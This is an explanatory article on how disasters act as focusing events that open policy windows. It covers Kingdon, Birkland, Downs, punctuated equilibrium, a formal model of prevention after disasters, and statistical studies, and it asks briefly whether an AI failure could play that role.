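# Focusing events and policy windows after technology disasters, and whether an AI failure would open one in time

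## What focusing events and policy windows are

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a problem. Policy scholars use the idea to explain why governments often leave a known danger alone for years and then legislate soon after a disaster. Such a disaster can open a policy window, a short period in which a law can pass that could not pass before. The idea grew out of research on health care, transport, oil spills and earthquakes. Anyone who expects governments to regulate dangerous AI systems only after a visible failure also relies on this idea, and has to ask whether such a failure would open a window and whether the law would come in time to help.

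The wreck of the *Exxon Valdez* in 1989 shows the pattern. The tanker spilled oil along the coast of Alaska, and television showed the rest of the United States the blackened beaches, birds and sea mammals. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over a law on cleaning up oil spills. In 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed national policy on preventing and responding to spills. The policy scholar Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), credits public outrage at the visible damage with ending the deadlock. After so many years of debate, legislators presumably learned little from the spill about the risks of moving oil by sea, but it brought a national audience into a dispute that had mostly been confined to specialists and lobbyists.

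### Three streams and a window

The best-known account of how this happens is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy. He wanted to know why a few problems get onto the agenda while most never do. The agenda is the set of problems that the public or an institution such as Congress is attending to at a given time.

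Kingdon described policymaking as three processes, which he called streams, that run more or less independently of one another. He rejected the orderly picture in which a politician notices a problem, officials draw up options and the politician picks the best. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), he reasoned that policymakers often turn to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist before the problem gets attention.

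In the problem stream, policymakers come to see some conditions as problems that government ought to solve. They learn of conditions from statistics, events and feedback on existing programmes, and they take only a fraction seriously at any time.

The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups draft, criticise and revise, often for years, in a process Kingdon called softening. The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and compatible with the specialists' values, with some chance of acceptance by the public and elected officials. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a restatement of the theory by the think tank Brookings, adds that the strongest proposals are easy to implement.

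The politics stream covers elections, pressure from interest groups and the national mood as politicians perceive it. It gives policymakers a reason to act or not to act. Kingdon thought that in many cases only a new government or a shift in the balance of Congress gives them a reason to act.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. The *Exxon Valdez* spill fits this description well. It supplied the problem, fourteen years of legislative argument had left ideas to draw on, and public anger changed the politics. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that such a coincidence is unusual. Many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

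Someone also has to join the streams, and Kingdon gave this role to policy entrepreneurs. These are people or groups who keep a proposal ready and attach it to a problem when a window opens. They may be elected politicians, interest group leaders or officials, and they often have the solution long before the problem. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) gives the USA Patriot Act as a model case. Congress passed it soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many, perhaps most, of its provisions on criminal law and intelligence gathering had been on the wish list of the American right for years. The national commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year later and reported in 2004. The hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock, and Congress addressed those weaknesses in other legislation.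 A window therefore favours whoever already has a proposal drafted, even if it has only a loose connection with the causes of the disaster.

According to Birkland, advocates of change hurry to tie their proposals to a disaster after it happens, while opponents try to delay action until the alarm has faded and people have begun to consider the cost of the remedy.

### From Kingdon's loose idea to Birkland's conditions

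Kingdon introduced focusing events as the "little push" that many problems need before people in government notice them. The push could be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive new machine that came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. He thought such symbols mostly reinforce a worry that people already have. Similarly, he thought a disaster may not hold attention for long if it touches nothing "already in the back of people's minds."

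Birkland thinks Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for three different things. A disaster happens at a particular time and place, outside the control of the main players. Advocates constantly make and spread symbols as part of their work. A politician's experience of an illness or a crime may explain why they take up a cause, but it is not a public event. The distinction matters for research because the CAT scanner, for example, became a symbol on no particular date, so researchers can't compare news coverage before and after. Birkland proposed limiting the definition to disasters.

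He had already supplied a stricter definition of the disasters in 1997, with five conditions.

A focusing event must be sudden. An earthquake gives no warning and a hurricane gives a few days. Suddenness matters partly because it makes a large public take in a problem all at once, which Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery" in 1972. It also affects blame. DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues (2021) observe in *During Disaster* that when people regard a harm as unforeseeable, the officials responsible can blame it on chance instead of their own failure.

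A focusing event must be relatively rare. In fields where disasters recur, specialists already know most of what the next one will reveal, so it adds little to the debate.

A focusing event must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so an accident that injures nobody can qualify. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, yet Birkland included nuclear accidents in his study alongside oil spills, hurricanes and earthquakes.

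A focusing event must harm, or threaten to harm, a definable place or what Birkland calls a community of interest, a group whose members share something other than where they live. The place can affect the reaction. Birkland suspects that the Alaskan spill would have looked like further damage to an already damaged environment if it had happened in an industrial harbour, whereas people who had never been to Alaska saw it as wilderness.

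Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. Otherwise, an agency or company that hears first can prepare its account of what happened or keep the matter among specialists, which gives the defenders of existing policy a head start.

Words such as "relatively" and "virtually" require judgement, so two careful people could classify the same borderline accident differently. But researchers can check the features the conditions describe, such as how many people died, how much property the event destroyed and how large an area it affected.

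Birkland calls an event that meets the conditions a *potential* focusing event, because the conditions describe the event as it happens and its effect on the agenda becomes apparent only later. He says his theory works backwards from effects that researchers observe over time, and he has argued that they can look for those effects in the two years after an event. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers counted only disasters that changed the agenda as focusing events, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition, and the study would leave out the disasters that changed nothing.

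### An air crash, road deaths and a pandemic

An airliner crash meets all five conditions. It happens without warning, it is rare, it kills many people in one place, and the transport minister and the public hear of it on the same day. Kingdon's interviews give a small example of the effect. His transport experts mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, the year a DC-10 crashed in Chicago, a few months after an airliner and a small aircraft collided over San Diego. The short time between the two crashes probably mattered. Kingdon held that people may dismiss one accident as a fluke but see two in quick succession as a trend, and DeLeo and colleagues report research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a window without accumulated earlier experience.

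Flying is statistically safer than driving, yet road deaths almost never act as focusing events. Each collision is sudden, but it involves a few people, happens somewhere different from the last one and rarely makes news beyond the district. The country sees the toll only when somebody adds it up. Road deaths are therefore an indicator, a statistic that reveals a problem gradually. Kingdon gave indicators, such as unemployment and crime rates, equal standing with focusing events as a route to a policy window. But someone has to take up the number, and many changes in the figures get no response. Interest groups, agencies and entrepreneurs use statistics to promote ideas they already favour, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* points out. A few hundred deaths in one aircraft make an event mainly because they happen together, whereas the same number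 scattered over a country's roads go into the monthly figures.

A pandemic falls somewhere between the two. In the first year of COVID-19, many commentators and academics called it a focusing event, and DeLeo and colleagues checked that claim against Birkland's conditions. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful, but it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is. Chinese health officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, the United States confirmed its first case on January 20, and the first known community spread there came in late February. Experts had expected a pandemic of some kind for years. The harm was also global, not concentrated in one place or community.

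The evidence on the last condition is a little thinner, because the *New York Times* covered the outbreak within a week of the Chinese report. The stronger evidence is that heavy coverage did not begin until February and March, when public health officials had already been working on the virus for weeks. Later reporting also showed that President Trump knew early how serious the virus was while playing it down in public.

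By the definition, COVID-19 was not a focusing event, yet it took over the agenda as thoroughly as any plane crash or oil spill. Mentions of emerging diseases in Congress and in the press rose sharply with the number of cases. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020. The first provided $8.3 billion for the public health response and became law two days after its introduction. An economic relief package of about $2 trillion followed before the end of March.

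DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and events lie on a continuum. They sort disease outbreaks by how fast cases mount and how long the effects last. Avian influenza cases accumulated slowly over several years, and American policymakers used the time to prepare, revisiting how emergency response was organised and the liability rules for vaccines. SARS came on fast in 2003 and was mostly over by spring, much like an ordinary disaster. COVID-19 was both fast and long. As its case counts climbed, people stopped following the individual figures and reacted to milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death, so the count began to have the effect of a series of events. A long crisis can also open several policy windows in turn, whereas an air crash usually opens one at most.

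This somewhat weakens the strict definition. Suddenness and concentration make attention more likely but are not necessary, because harm that builds up quickly enough can also draw attention. The weaker definition still excludes harm that builds up slowly. The smaller Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s, mostly confined to particular regions of Africa, never had enough cases to concern policymakers in Washington.

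### Attention, discussion, law and lasting law

People who say that a disaster "changed things" may mean any of four outcomes, and evidence of one is poor evidence of the others.

Attention is the easiest to produce and to measure. Researchers count news stories or mentions in the *Congressional Record*, the account of what members say on the floor, and most disasters raise the count for a while.

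An event can change what people discuss as well as how much they discuss it. DeLeo and colleagues say that the agenda has changed only when the event leads government to explore what it might do about the failures the event exposed. Birkland later acknowledged that his early work could not fully capture this, because he had measured the size of the agenda around each event but not what participants were saying. Discussion also doesn't always converge on a cause. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, violent music and video games, lax parents, inattentive communities and too little funding for prevention programmes, and each explanation had its own remedy.

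School shootings get enormous attention but seldom lead to much change in policy. One reason is that when people are already bitterly divided over an issue, each side uses the event to flood the debate with its own account and crowd out the other's. Another is that a legislature's powers are limited. Of the remedies proposed after Columbine, Congress settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for security and violence prevention, which it had the power to enact. It could not easily restrict entertainment, and it does not run the schools.

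The hardest outcome to achieve is a law that lasts and changes how institutions behave after public attention fades. Downs expected the public to lose interest as the costs of a remedy became clear, and the reforms people had demanded could fade too. Birkland agrees that interest fades but argues that some changes last, citing the Oil Pollution Act and the worldwide tightening of aviation security after September 11. Many laws enacted after disasters only send more money to existing programmes, so passing a statute does not prove that institutions have changed. DeLeo and colleagues checked the eleven pandemic laws of 2020 for such change. They found relief payments, loans, testing and looser rules for existing programmes, but nothing that altered an institution to prevent the next pandemic.

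## Theories of why accidents do or do not lead to laws

Kingdon's three streams explain why a policy window needs a problem, a solution and favourable politics at the same moment, but not how long the window stays open, who gains from it, or why a frightening disaster can leave the law unchanged. Several scholars have tried to answer those questions, and their theories predict different outcomes after an accident.

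### Alarm that fades as the costs become clear

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that what Americans see as a crisis depends less on actual conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. At first a harmful condition exists but gets little public attention. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it. Gradually people realise that real progress would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups of the population. As they do, interest declines, and in the last stage attention settles at a lower level, though usually a higher one than before the discovery.

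This implies that attention to an accident will fall even if the danger has not, and that it will fall sooner when the remedy is expensive or affects many people. A law is most likely to pass while the public is still enthusiastic and before anyone has calculated the cost.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that Downs did not make clear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. If they realise them before, the window closes without a law. If they realise them afterwards, the government has already created an agency with a budget, staff and clients, who have reasons to defend it once the public has moved on. Whether a law passes therefore depends a good deal on whether legislators act before the public learns what it will cost.

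Downs based the cycle on his impression of one issue. As Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) note, he published soon after the first Earth Day, when concern about the environment was still rising. Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle by using the official manual of the United States government to count the occasions on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. They recorded 2,071 between March 1933 and July 1982 and found that activity came in bursts, with 54 percent of all the changes in energy and 67 percent of those in environmental policy falling between 1970 and the early 1980s. But in the five policy areas that showed the pattern most clearly, including defence and transport, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

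This is decent evidence that surges of interest create lasting institutions, but weaker evidence about accidents, because many of the peaks followed the New Deal, the Second World War and the energy crisis. The federal government also grew over those fifty years, which alone could have raised the later counts. And as the two authors admit, officials can reorganise an agency without changing what it does.

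### Long stability broken by bursts

The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones observed that most policies barely change from year to year, while a few change dramatically. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium and explain both the quiet years and the upheavals by the same institutions. A government can't attend to everything at once, so it leaves most subjects to small groups of specialists, each typically made up of an agency, a few legislators and the industry concerned. The theory calls such a group's control of its subject a policy monopoly. The group keeps that control partly because the public, if it thinks about the subject at all, sees it favourably.

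Large policy changes follow a rough sequence, starting when an accident or a new argument draws attention to a subject. Most of the new attention is critical, and criticism attracts more criticism. The subject then passes from specialists, who can work on hundreds of questions at once, to national leaders, who take up a few at a time. Other committees and agencies claim a say, the specialists lose their exclusive control, and policy changes sharply before settling into a new arrangement. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* explains the size of the change by how people define the issue. Only modest change is possible when public debate reinforces the existing policy, but a major reversal becomes possible when debate questions the policy's foundations.

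Researchers can check the theory's predictions after an accident. News coverage will become more hostile and more committees will hold hearings, but a large change will come only if the old group loses control of the subject. If the same few people still control it a year later, the theory predicts small adjustments. Researchers should also look outside the national legislature, because in the cases that Baumgartner and Jones collected with other scholars, large national changes often grew out of isolated local decisions that others copied.

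American nuclear power shows why the order of events matters. For years the Atomic Energy Commission, whose job was to promote the technology, ran policy with a single joint committee of Congress, and the public thought of nuclear power as cheap, plentiful and safe. By the mid-1970s people increasingly saw it as risky, and several congressional committees and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had replaced the old arrangement. Baumgartner and Jones judged that the civilian nuclear programme was dead for practical purposes by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident often blamed for killing it. A researcher whose data began in 1979 would credit the accident with a change that was already well advanced.

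### Widening a dispute and containing it

Attention alone doesn't produce criticism, because someone has to voice it. Birkland drew on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it. People who are losing a quiet dispute among specialists have a reason to bring in bystanders, while those who are winning have a reason to keep the dispute small, which is called issue containment.

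A disaster suddenly gives an audience to the side that had been losing a policy debate. Its members describe the event as a failure of policy, name it as often as they can, and argue that the rules they had proposed would have prevented it or reduced the harm. Defenders of the existing policy try to keep the event separate from it. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and mentioned particular spills by name. Oil companies appeared less often and talked about oil spills in general.

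Incumbents behave differently when the harm is hard to see. The nuclear industry testified readily after Three Mile Island, because it could present an accident with no visible damage as proof that the safety systems had worked. These are only two cases, and they differ in other ways, since opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. Still, they suggest that defenders of existing policy will testify less after a disaster with vivid victims than after one whose damage is open to argument, which researchers can test by counting witnesses.

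After an accident, delay helps incumbents, because the existing rules stay in place unless critics win a change. The American gun lobby is practised at using delay. After school shootings, it argues that using a tragedy for political gain is wrong and that lawmakers shouldn't act in haste and emotion. The second argument might be sincere or sensible in a given case, but the delay also helps opponents of change.

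### What an event can mean

In his early work, Birkland assumed that people learn from disasters. An event exposes a failure, investigators trace its cause, debate narrows to a few explanations, and legislators fix what went wrong. In 2019 he called this account "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete.

His main objection is that more attention and information need not make a problem clearer. Aviation security experts, for example, did not regard the September 11 hijackers' method of rushing the cockpits as new. The attacks also gathered old proposals into one large discussion instead of narrowing the debate to checkpoints and cockpit doors. People who had long wanted better bomb detectors or tighter controls on airport staff now had an opportunity to ask for them.

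Birkland now thinks a large event becomes a symbol that each side can interpret to suit its aims. People could take the *Exxon Valdez* spill as evidence that the government regulated tankers too loosely, that one crew was careless on one night, or that Americans use too much oil. This ambiguity helps anyone who wants a law, because people who disagree about the cause may still agree on a bill. If an event settled who was to blame, the losing side might harden its position, and he suspects mass shootings in the United States have had a similar effect.

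His revised chain begins with a burst of explanations and proposals, most of which existed beforehand. Over time, the proposals narrow to those that are constitutional, affordable and politically possible. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it doesn't create new politics by itself. If this is right, most provisions of a law passed after an accident should appear in documents written before it. Policy should also have been moving in the same direction already, or have been stuck over a proposal that was ready.

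The revision fits the cases better than the original, but it is harder to disprove. Under it, an event may clarify or confuse, and may break a deadlock, accelerate a trend or change nothing, so a supporter can explain nearly any outcome afterwards. Birkland believes that knowing the event and the specialists around it would allow some prediction, though he presented these ideas in a conference paper as hypotheses for future research. He also points out that scholars usually study fields where disasters are common, which may bias their conclusions.

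### A model in which a disaster lowers prevention

Downs wrote about the cost of the remedy, but the disaster has a cost too, which may leave a government less able to pay for prevention. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) builds a formal model around this possibility for climate policy, where prevention means cutting emissions.

The model has two periods. In the first, the government sees whether a disaster has happened and divides national output among consumption, prevention and reconstruction, which adds to the capital available later. It wants to be re-elected, so it chooses what a typical voter would judge best. In the second period another disaster may strike, and nobody makes decisions.

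| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D₀ | 1 if a disaster happens in the first period, 0 if not |
| δ | share of output that a disaster destroys |
| A, K₀ | productivity and starting capital, so that normal output is AK₀ |
| m, r | spending on prevention and on reconstruction |
| C₀ | consumption in the first period |
| H₀, Ĥ₁ | the underlying hazard now, and voters' belief about the hazard next period |
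| p(H) | probability of a disaster when the hazard is H |
| α | how far one unit of prevention lowers the hazard |
| ρ | share of the present hazard that persists |
| ψ | how far a disaster raises the expected hazard |
| θ | how strongly voters overreact to a surprise |
| β | weight the government gives to the future |
| Θ | how much voters dislike an uncertain future, beyond ordinary caution |

Two equations describe what a disaster does. The first gives the resources left for consumption:

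C₀ = AK₀(1 − δD₀) − m − r

The second gives voters' belief about the coming hazard, where E[D₀] is the probability of the disaster before it happened:

Ĥ₁ = ρH₀ − αm + ψD₀ + θψ(D₀ − E[D₀])

The last term is the overreaction. It comes from what economists call diagnostic expectations, in which people give too much weight to whatever a striking event seems to be evidence of. A disaster raises the perceived hazard by (1 + θ)ψ, whereas a calm observer's estimate would rise by ψ. In this model every disaster therefore gets attention, and the open question is how the government responds.

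The government spends on prevention until the last unit costs voters as much as it benefits them:

u′(C₀) = βα p′(Ĥ₁) M

The left side is the satisfaction voters lose by giving up one more unit of consumption. On the right, αp′(Ĥ₁) is how much one more unit of prevention reduces the perceived probability of disaster, and M is what voters would gain from each unit of that reduction. A disaster can raise both sides. It shrinks output, so giving up consumption hurts more, and it makes the danger look greater, so prevention may be worth more.

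Galanis and colleagues call the second force S:

S = (1 + θ)ψβα[p″(Ĥ₁)M − Θp′(Ĥ₁)²M²]

The opposing force, Λ̃, starts from δAK₀ × |u″(C₀)|, the extra pain of giving up consumption when output has fallen. This is scaled down because the government can also trim reconstruction. Λ̃ also includes a term for voters who fear another disaster and want more capital as a buffer. A disaster lowers prevention when Λ̃ > S at every step as the economy's exposure rises from none to the full disaster.

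In the formula for S, greater fear increases the benefit of prevention only through p″, so a unit of prevention must remove more risk when the hazard is high than when it is low. If it removes the same amount either way, p″ is zero and fear adds nothing, so any loss of output reduces prevention. The part of the formula with Θ works against prevention. Voters who already think a disaster very likely get less reassurance from a slightly lower chance, so beyond some point more alarm can even reduce prevention.

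As a small example with invented numbers, suppose satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, Θ is zero, and risk rises exponentially with the hazard, so the benefit of prevention is proportional to the perceived probability of disaster. Output is 100, β is 0.8, and 36 units of capital will survive into the next period. With no disaster, the government's best choice is 75 for consumption, 24 for reconstruction and 1 for prevention, and voters put the probability of a future disaster at 20 percent.

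Now a disaster destroys 18 units of output. If prevention stayed at 1, consumption would fall to 65 and reconstruction to 16. The loss from taking one more unit from consumption would rise from 1/75 to 1/65, or by about 15 percent. Prevention therefore falls unless the perceived probability also rises by more than 15 percent, to a little over 23 percent. If the disaster raises it to 22 percent, voters are more worried, but the best level of prevention still drops from 1 to about 0.89. If the disaster raises it to 25 percent, the best level of prevention rises to about 1.19.

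Doubling a disaster's severity, δ, roughly doubles both the squeeze on resources, which discourages prevention, and the value of further prevention, so greater severity alone doesn't determine whether prevention rises or falls. Beyond that approximation, the squeeze gets steadily more painful as severity increases, while the value of further prevention may level off. Galanis and colleagues therefore expect the most severe disasters to be the most likely to reduce prevention. They call this a comparison of direct effects because they haven't shown that it holds once the government adjusts all its spending.

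Alarm and lost resources can also affect prevention for different lengths of time. In a longer version of the model, the change in prevention t years after the disaster can take the form aλ_Hᵗ − bλ_Kᵗ, where a is the initial push from alarm, b is the initial drag from lost resources, and λ_H and λ_K are the fractions of each that remain from one year to the next. If, again with invented numbers, a is 2, b is 1, λ_H is 0.7 and λ_K is 0.9, prevention rises at first but falls below its normal level after about 2.8 years, because the alarm fades faster than the economic damage.

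Galanis and colleagues have thin evidence for the pattern, and they present it as an illustration, not a test. Eight major storms struck Western Europe in early 1990. The researchers selected the four countries whose number of climate-related disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above their own average: Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Over the following decade, these countries had on average 0.3 fewer laws on cutting emissions than twelve neighbours, a large gap when the average country had only about 0.3 in total. Luxembourg suffered the worst damage, about 3 percent of GDP, and had the largest rise in concern about global warming, 30 percentage points.

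But the grouping is odd. Finland, with two disasters in 1990, counts as hard hit, while Belgium, with six, and Austria, with five, are in the comparison group because they have more disasters in ordinary years. When the threshold drops to three standard deviations, the effect is no longer statistically significant. None of the countries had passed such a law in the 1980s, so the earlier record can't show whether the two groups were on similar paths.

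Several of the model's assumptions may not hold for technology accidents. The most important is that a single number, δ, stands for both the damage just done and the damage voters fear next time. That is reasonable for storms, but an accident at a nuclear plant or a failure of an AI system might do little damage and still convince people that a far worse one is possible. The resource squeeze would then be very small while the fear remained strong, so the model's logic would favour more prevention.

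In the model, prevention and reconstruction also compete for national output. But a government can often make a technology safer by ordering companies to change what they do, which costs the treasury little, although the companies and their customers still pay. Legislators' time would still be scarce. Galanis and colleagues sketch an informal version in which a disaster puts officials into a crisis frame of mind and crowds out long-term planning even when money is available. That version applies more easily to technology.

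Their government also knows that prevention works, since α is positive, and it faces no organised opponent. After a technology accident, there may be no known remedy that works, and the industry responsible will usually argue against one. So when an accident costs the country little, the obstacles in the other theories are more likely than a shortage of money to determine the outcome.

The table sets out what each theory would lead a researcher to expect after an accident, and what would count against it.

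| Theory | Steps | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Alarm and enthusiasm; people realise the cost; interest declines | Attention falls even if the danger remains; costly remedies pass early or not at all | Attention stays high after the costs are widely known, or expensive laws pass long after the event |
| Punctuated equilibrium (Baumgartner and Jones) | Attention brings criticism; new committees and agencies step in; the controlling group loses its hold | Large change only where the group loses control, otherwise small adjustments | Major change while the same group stays in charge and coverage stays friendly |
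| Expansion and containment (Birkland) | Critics tie the event to a policy failure; incumbents play it down and delay | Incumbents go quiet after visible harm and speak up when the harm is disputed; change is likelier if the dispute widens quickly | Witness lists and arguments look the same before and after the event |
| 2019 revision (Birkland) | Many explanations appear; groups attach existing remedies; the list shrinks to what is feasible | Most provisions predate the event, which speeds a trend or breaks a deadlock | Laws consist mainly of new ideas that came from investigating the event |
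| Belief against resources (Galanis and colleagues) | The disaster raises perceived danger and destroys output; the stronger force decides | Prevention falls when the resource squeeze outweighs the effect of greater fear | Heavy losses regularly lead to more prevention where fear has risen only slightly |

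## Statistical studies of disasters, attention and policy change

To test parts of these theories, some researchers count what people say in committee hearings, speeches and newspapers after a disaster, and others score what governments do about the danger. The counts show fairly clearly that disasters can raise attention, though some raise it far more than others. The scores are harder to interpret, and two studies that used the same records reached different conclusions.

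### Witnesses before Congress

In a 1998 article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, Birkland studied congressional testimony on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He coded whether the testimony concerned a specific event and how negative its tone was. Using the same codes for all four subjects allowed him to compare natural disasters with industrial accidents.

Witnesses testifying about oil spills discussed a specific event much more often than those testifying about nuclear power. The tone turned sharply negative after spills but not after nuclear accidents.

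The visible damage from spills may explain some of this gap, but the frequency of accidents could too. Tankers spill oil fairly often, while the American nuclear industry had no other accident as prominent as Three Mile Island, so witnesses on oil had more events to discuss. Nuclear power also already had many critics by the late 1970s, so the tone had less room to worsen.

Testimony counts are also a limited measure because they partly reflect the choices of committee chairs, who decide whether to hold hearings and whom to invite. A disaster that Congress ignored would leave no testimony to code.

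### Outbreaks, speeches and headlines

DeLeo and colleagues based their judgment that COVID-19 was not a focusing event on its history, but they also measured how much disease outbreaks affect the agenda. For each of the 103 quarters from 1995 through the third quarter of 2020, they counted the *Congressional Record* entries that mentioned COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine flu or Ebola, and the *New York Times* stories that named one of them in the headline or opening paragraph. They compared these counts with the World Health Organization's figures for cases worldwide.

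When they excluded COVID-19 and combined the other diseases, they found that attention rose with the number of cases. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), or about 39,500 cases, was associated with roughly 26 percent more entries in the *Record* and 48 percent more newspaper stories.

When they estimated each disease separately, however, attention did not follow the number of people who fell ill. About eight extra cases of avian influenza in a quarter were associated with roughly a third more entries in the *Record*, while about 685 extra cases of SARS were associated with only about a sixth more. Swine influenza made hundreds of thousands of people ill in 2009, but they could not distinguish its effect on either count from zero. Avian influenza never infected more than 120 people a year, but officials feared that it would start spreading from person to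 person. Congress seems to have responded to what the disease might become, which fits Birkland's view that an event can draw attention by revealing a possible future harm.

The counting method may explain some of the differences. A search for "swine flu" misses a story that says only "H1N1", and a search for "avian influenza" misses "bird flu". The model also compares cases and attention within the same quarter, so it would miss attention that came before most of the cases, as might happen when early reports frighten people.

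COVID-19 had by far the largest effect, but its size is uncertain. DeLeo and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.706 for Congress and 3.394 for the newspaper. They interpreted these as increases of almost 70 percent and more than 300 percent for every additional 1.7 million cases. Their type of model, a negative binomial regression, normally takes this form:

log(expected count) = a + b × (cases, in standard deviations) + the other diseases

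In that form, a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the count by eᵇ. A coefficient of 0.706 would double the entries in the *Record*, and 3.394 would multiply newspaper stories by nearly thirty. The newspaper figure can't hold over the whole range. Almost all the COVID-19 cases fell in the last three of the 103 quarters, so the worst quarter must have been more than five standard deviations above the average. Multiplying by thirty for each standard deviation would give more than a billion stories in that quarter. The finding that COVID-19 drew more attention than earlier outbreaks is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages for it. The researchers also urge caution because they had only nine months of COVID-19 data.

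The study did not test statistically whether attention led to laws. It cites earlier research that found fairly robust policy change in Congress after avian influenza and Ebola, yet in its own model the 2014 Ebola epidemic had no statistically significant effect on mentions in the *Congressional Record*. If both findings are right, Congress can change policy on a subject without mentioning it much more often, so a count of mentions is a poor measure of what Congress enacted.

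### One disaster or several

O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, used a more direct measure of policy, whether an American state buys out land that floods, to ask if the rarity of an event matters more than the accumulation of several events. She reasoned that one flood leaves people unsure what the problem is and what would solve it, and that repeated floods make this uncertainty easier to manage. Her indices added up focusing events over the ten years before a state changed its policy.

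Her results support the usual view that a focusing event can trigger change, but they also suggest that the total over the three years before the change matters. She describes the second finding as exploratory, a pattern to test on new data. With ten years to choose from, some span might fit well by chance. DeLeo and colleagues cite her for the claim that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, but that is stronger than her own summary, which allows for both single and accumulated events.

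*Local adaptation policy responses to extreme weather events* (Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray, 2020) found something similar in some places but not in others. It compared 15 cases of extreme weather in American communities to see which communities went on to adopt "future-oriented" policies, meaning ones that prepare for later events. The study used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. Researchers using this method score each case from 0 to 1 on how fully it meets each condition, then look for combinations of conditions that regularly occur with the outcome, rather than estimating an average effect for each factor. The method suits this subject because policy change may require several conditions at once.

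They found two main combinations of conditions that led communities to adopt policies, and both required a high-impact event. Democratic communities adopted policies when the event also got heavy media coverage. Republican communities did so when they had also been through other uncommon weather events recently. Accumulated experience therefore seems to have mattered where the local majority was probably less inclined to act on climate change, while a single event could be enough elsewhere if it was heavily covered.

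The sample is small for conclusions this specific. The two combinations involve four conditions, which can combine in sixteen ways, more than the number of cases, so one or two communities could have decided the result. All the communities had experienced extreme weather, so the finding that a high-impact event is necessary rests on comparing serious events with milder ones. It doesn't show whether communities without extreme weather adopted similar policies anyway.

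### Two answers from the same records

Two studies have looked for the effect of disasters on policy across the world. Both use countries' progress reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations-coordinated programme that governments adopted in 2005. Every two years, countries scored their progress on 22 activities, such as early warning, education and preparedness, from 1 for minor progress to 5 for comprehensive achievement. Both studies take their disaster figures from EM-DAT, an international database that includes an event if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help.

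Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries. They measured policy change as the change in each country's average score from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015. They compared this with the number of natural disasters in 2007–2011 and with the deaths, economic losses and people affected. Because 50 deaths might be ordinary in one country and shocking in another, they divided each of these figures by the country's long-term average. They repeated the analysis with averages going back 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

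About three quarters of the countries reported improvement, but its correlations with disasters were very weak and slightly negative, even after the researchers allowed for national income, the type of hazard and the country's starting score. On most measures, countries that had suffered unusually badly reported somewhat less progress than the others. There were some exceptions. For example, countries reported more progress on preparedness after large economic losses, though this depended on which long-term average the researchers used.

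Countries varied widely. Japan and Chile both had economic losses far above their 30-year averages, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement of any country while Japan reported no change. Japan's losses included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. It did replace its nuclear regulator in 2012, but general scores for disaster planning might easily miss such a reform.

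Wanner (2020), in *Drivers of Change in National Disaster Governance under the Hyogo Framework*, found that disasters did matter. Nohrstedt and another of the 2021 researchers supervised his work. He compared each national report with that country's previous one and classified the change as decline, little change or progress. He then used an ordered regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the chance of being in a higher category.

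| | Nohrstedt and colleagues | Wanner |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 85 | 64 |
| Disasters | All natural hazards, including epidemics | Natural hazards except biological ones |
| Standard for severity | The country's own average over 10 to 40 years | For deaths and damage, the 20 years before the framework; for people affected, the total population |
| Policy change | Average score in 2011–2015 minus average in 2007–2011 | Change from one report to the next, in three categories |
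| Analysis | Group comparisons and correlations, one measure at a time | Regression on 110 to 112 observations, all factors together |
| Result | No association, or a slightly negative one | Progress likelier with damage and share of people affected, less likely with deaths |

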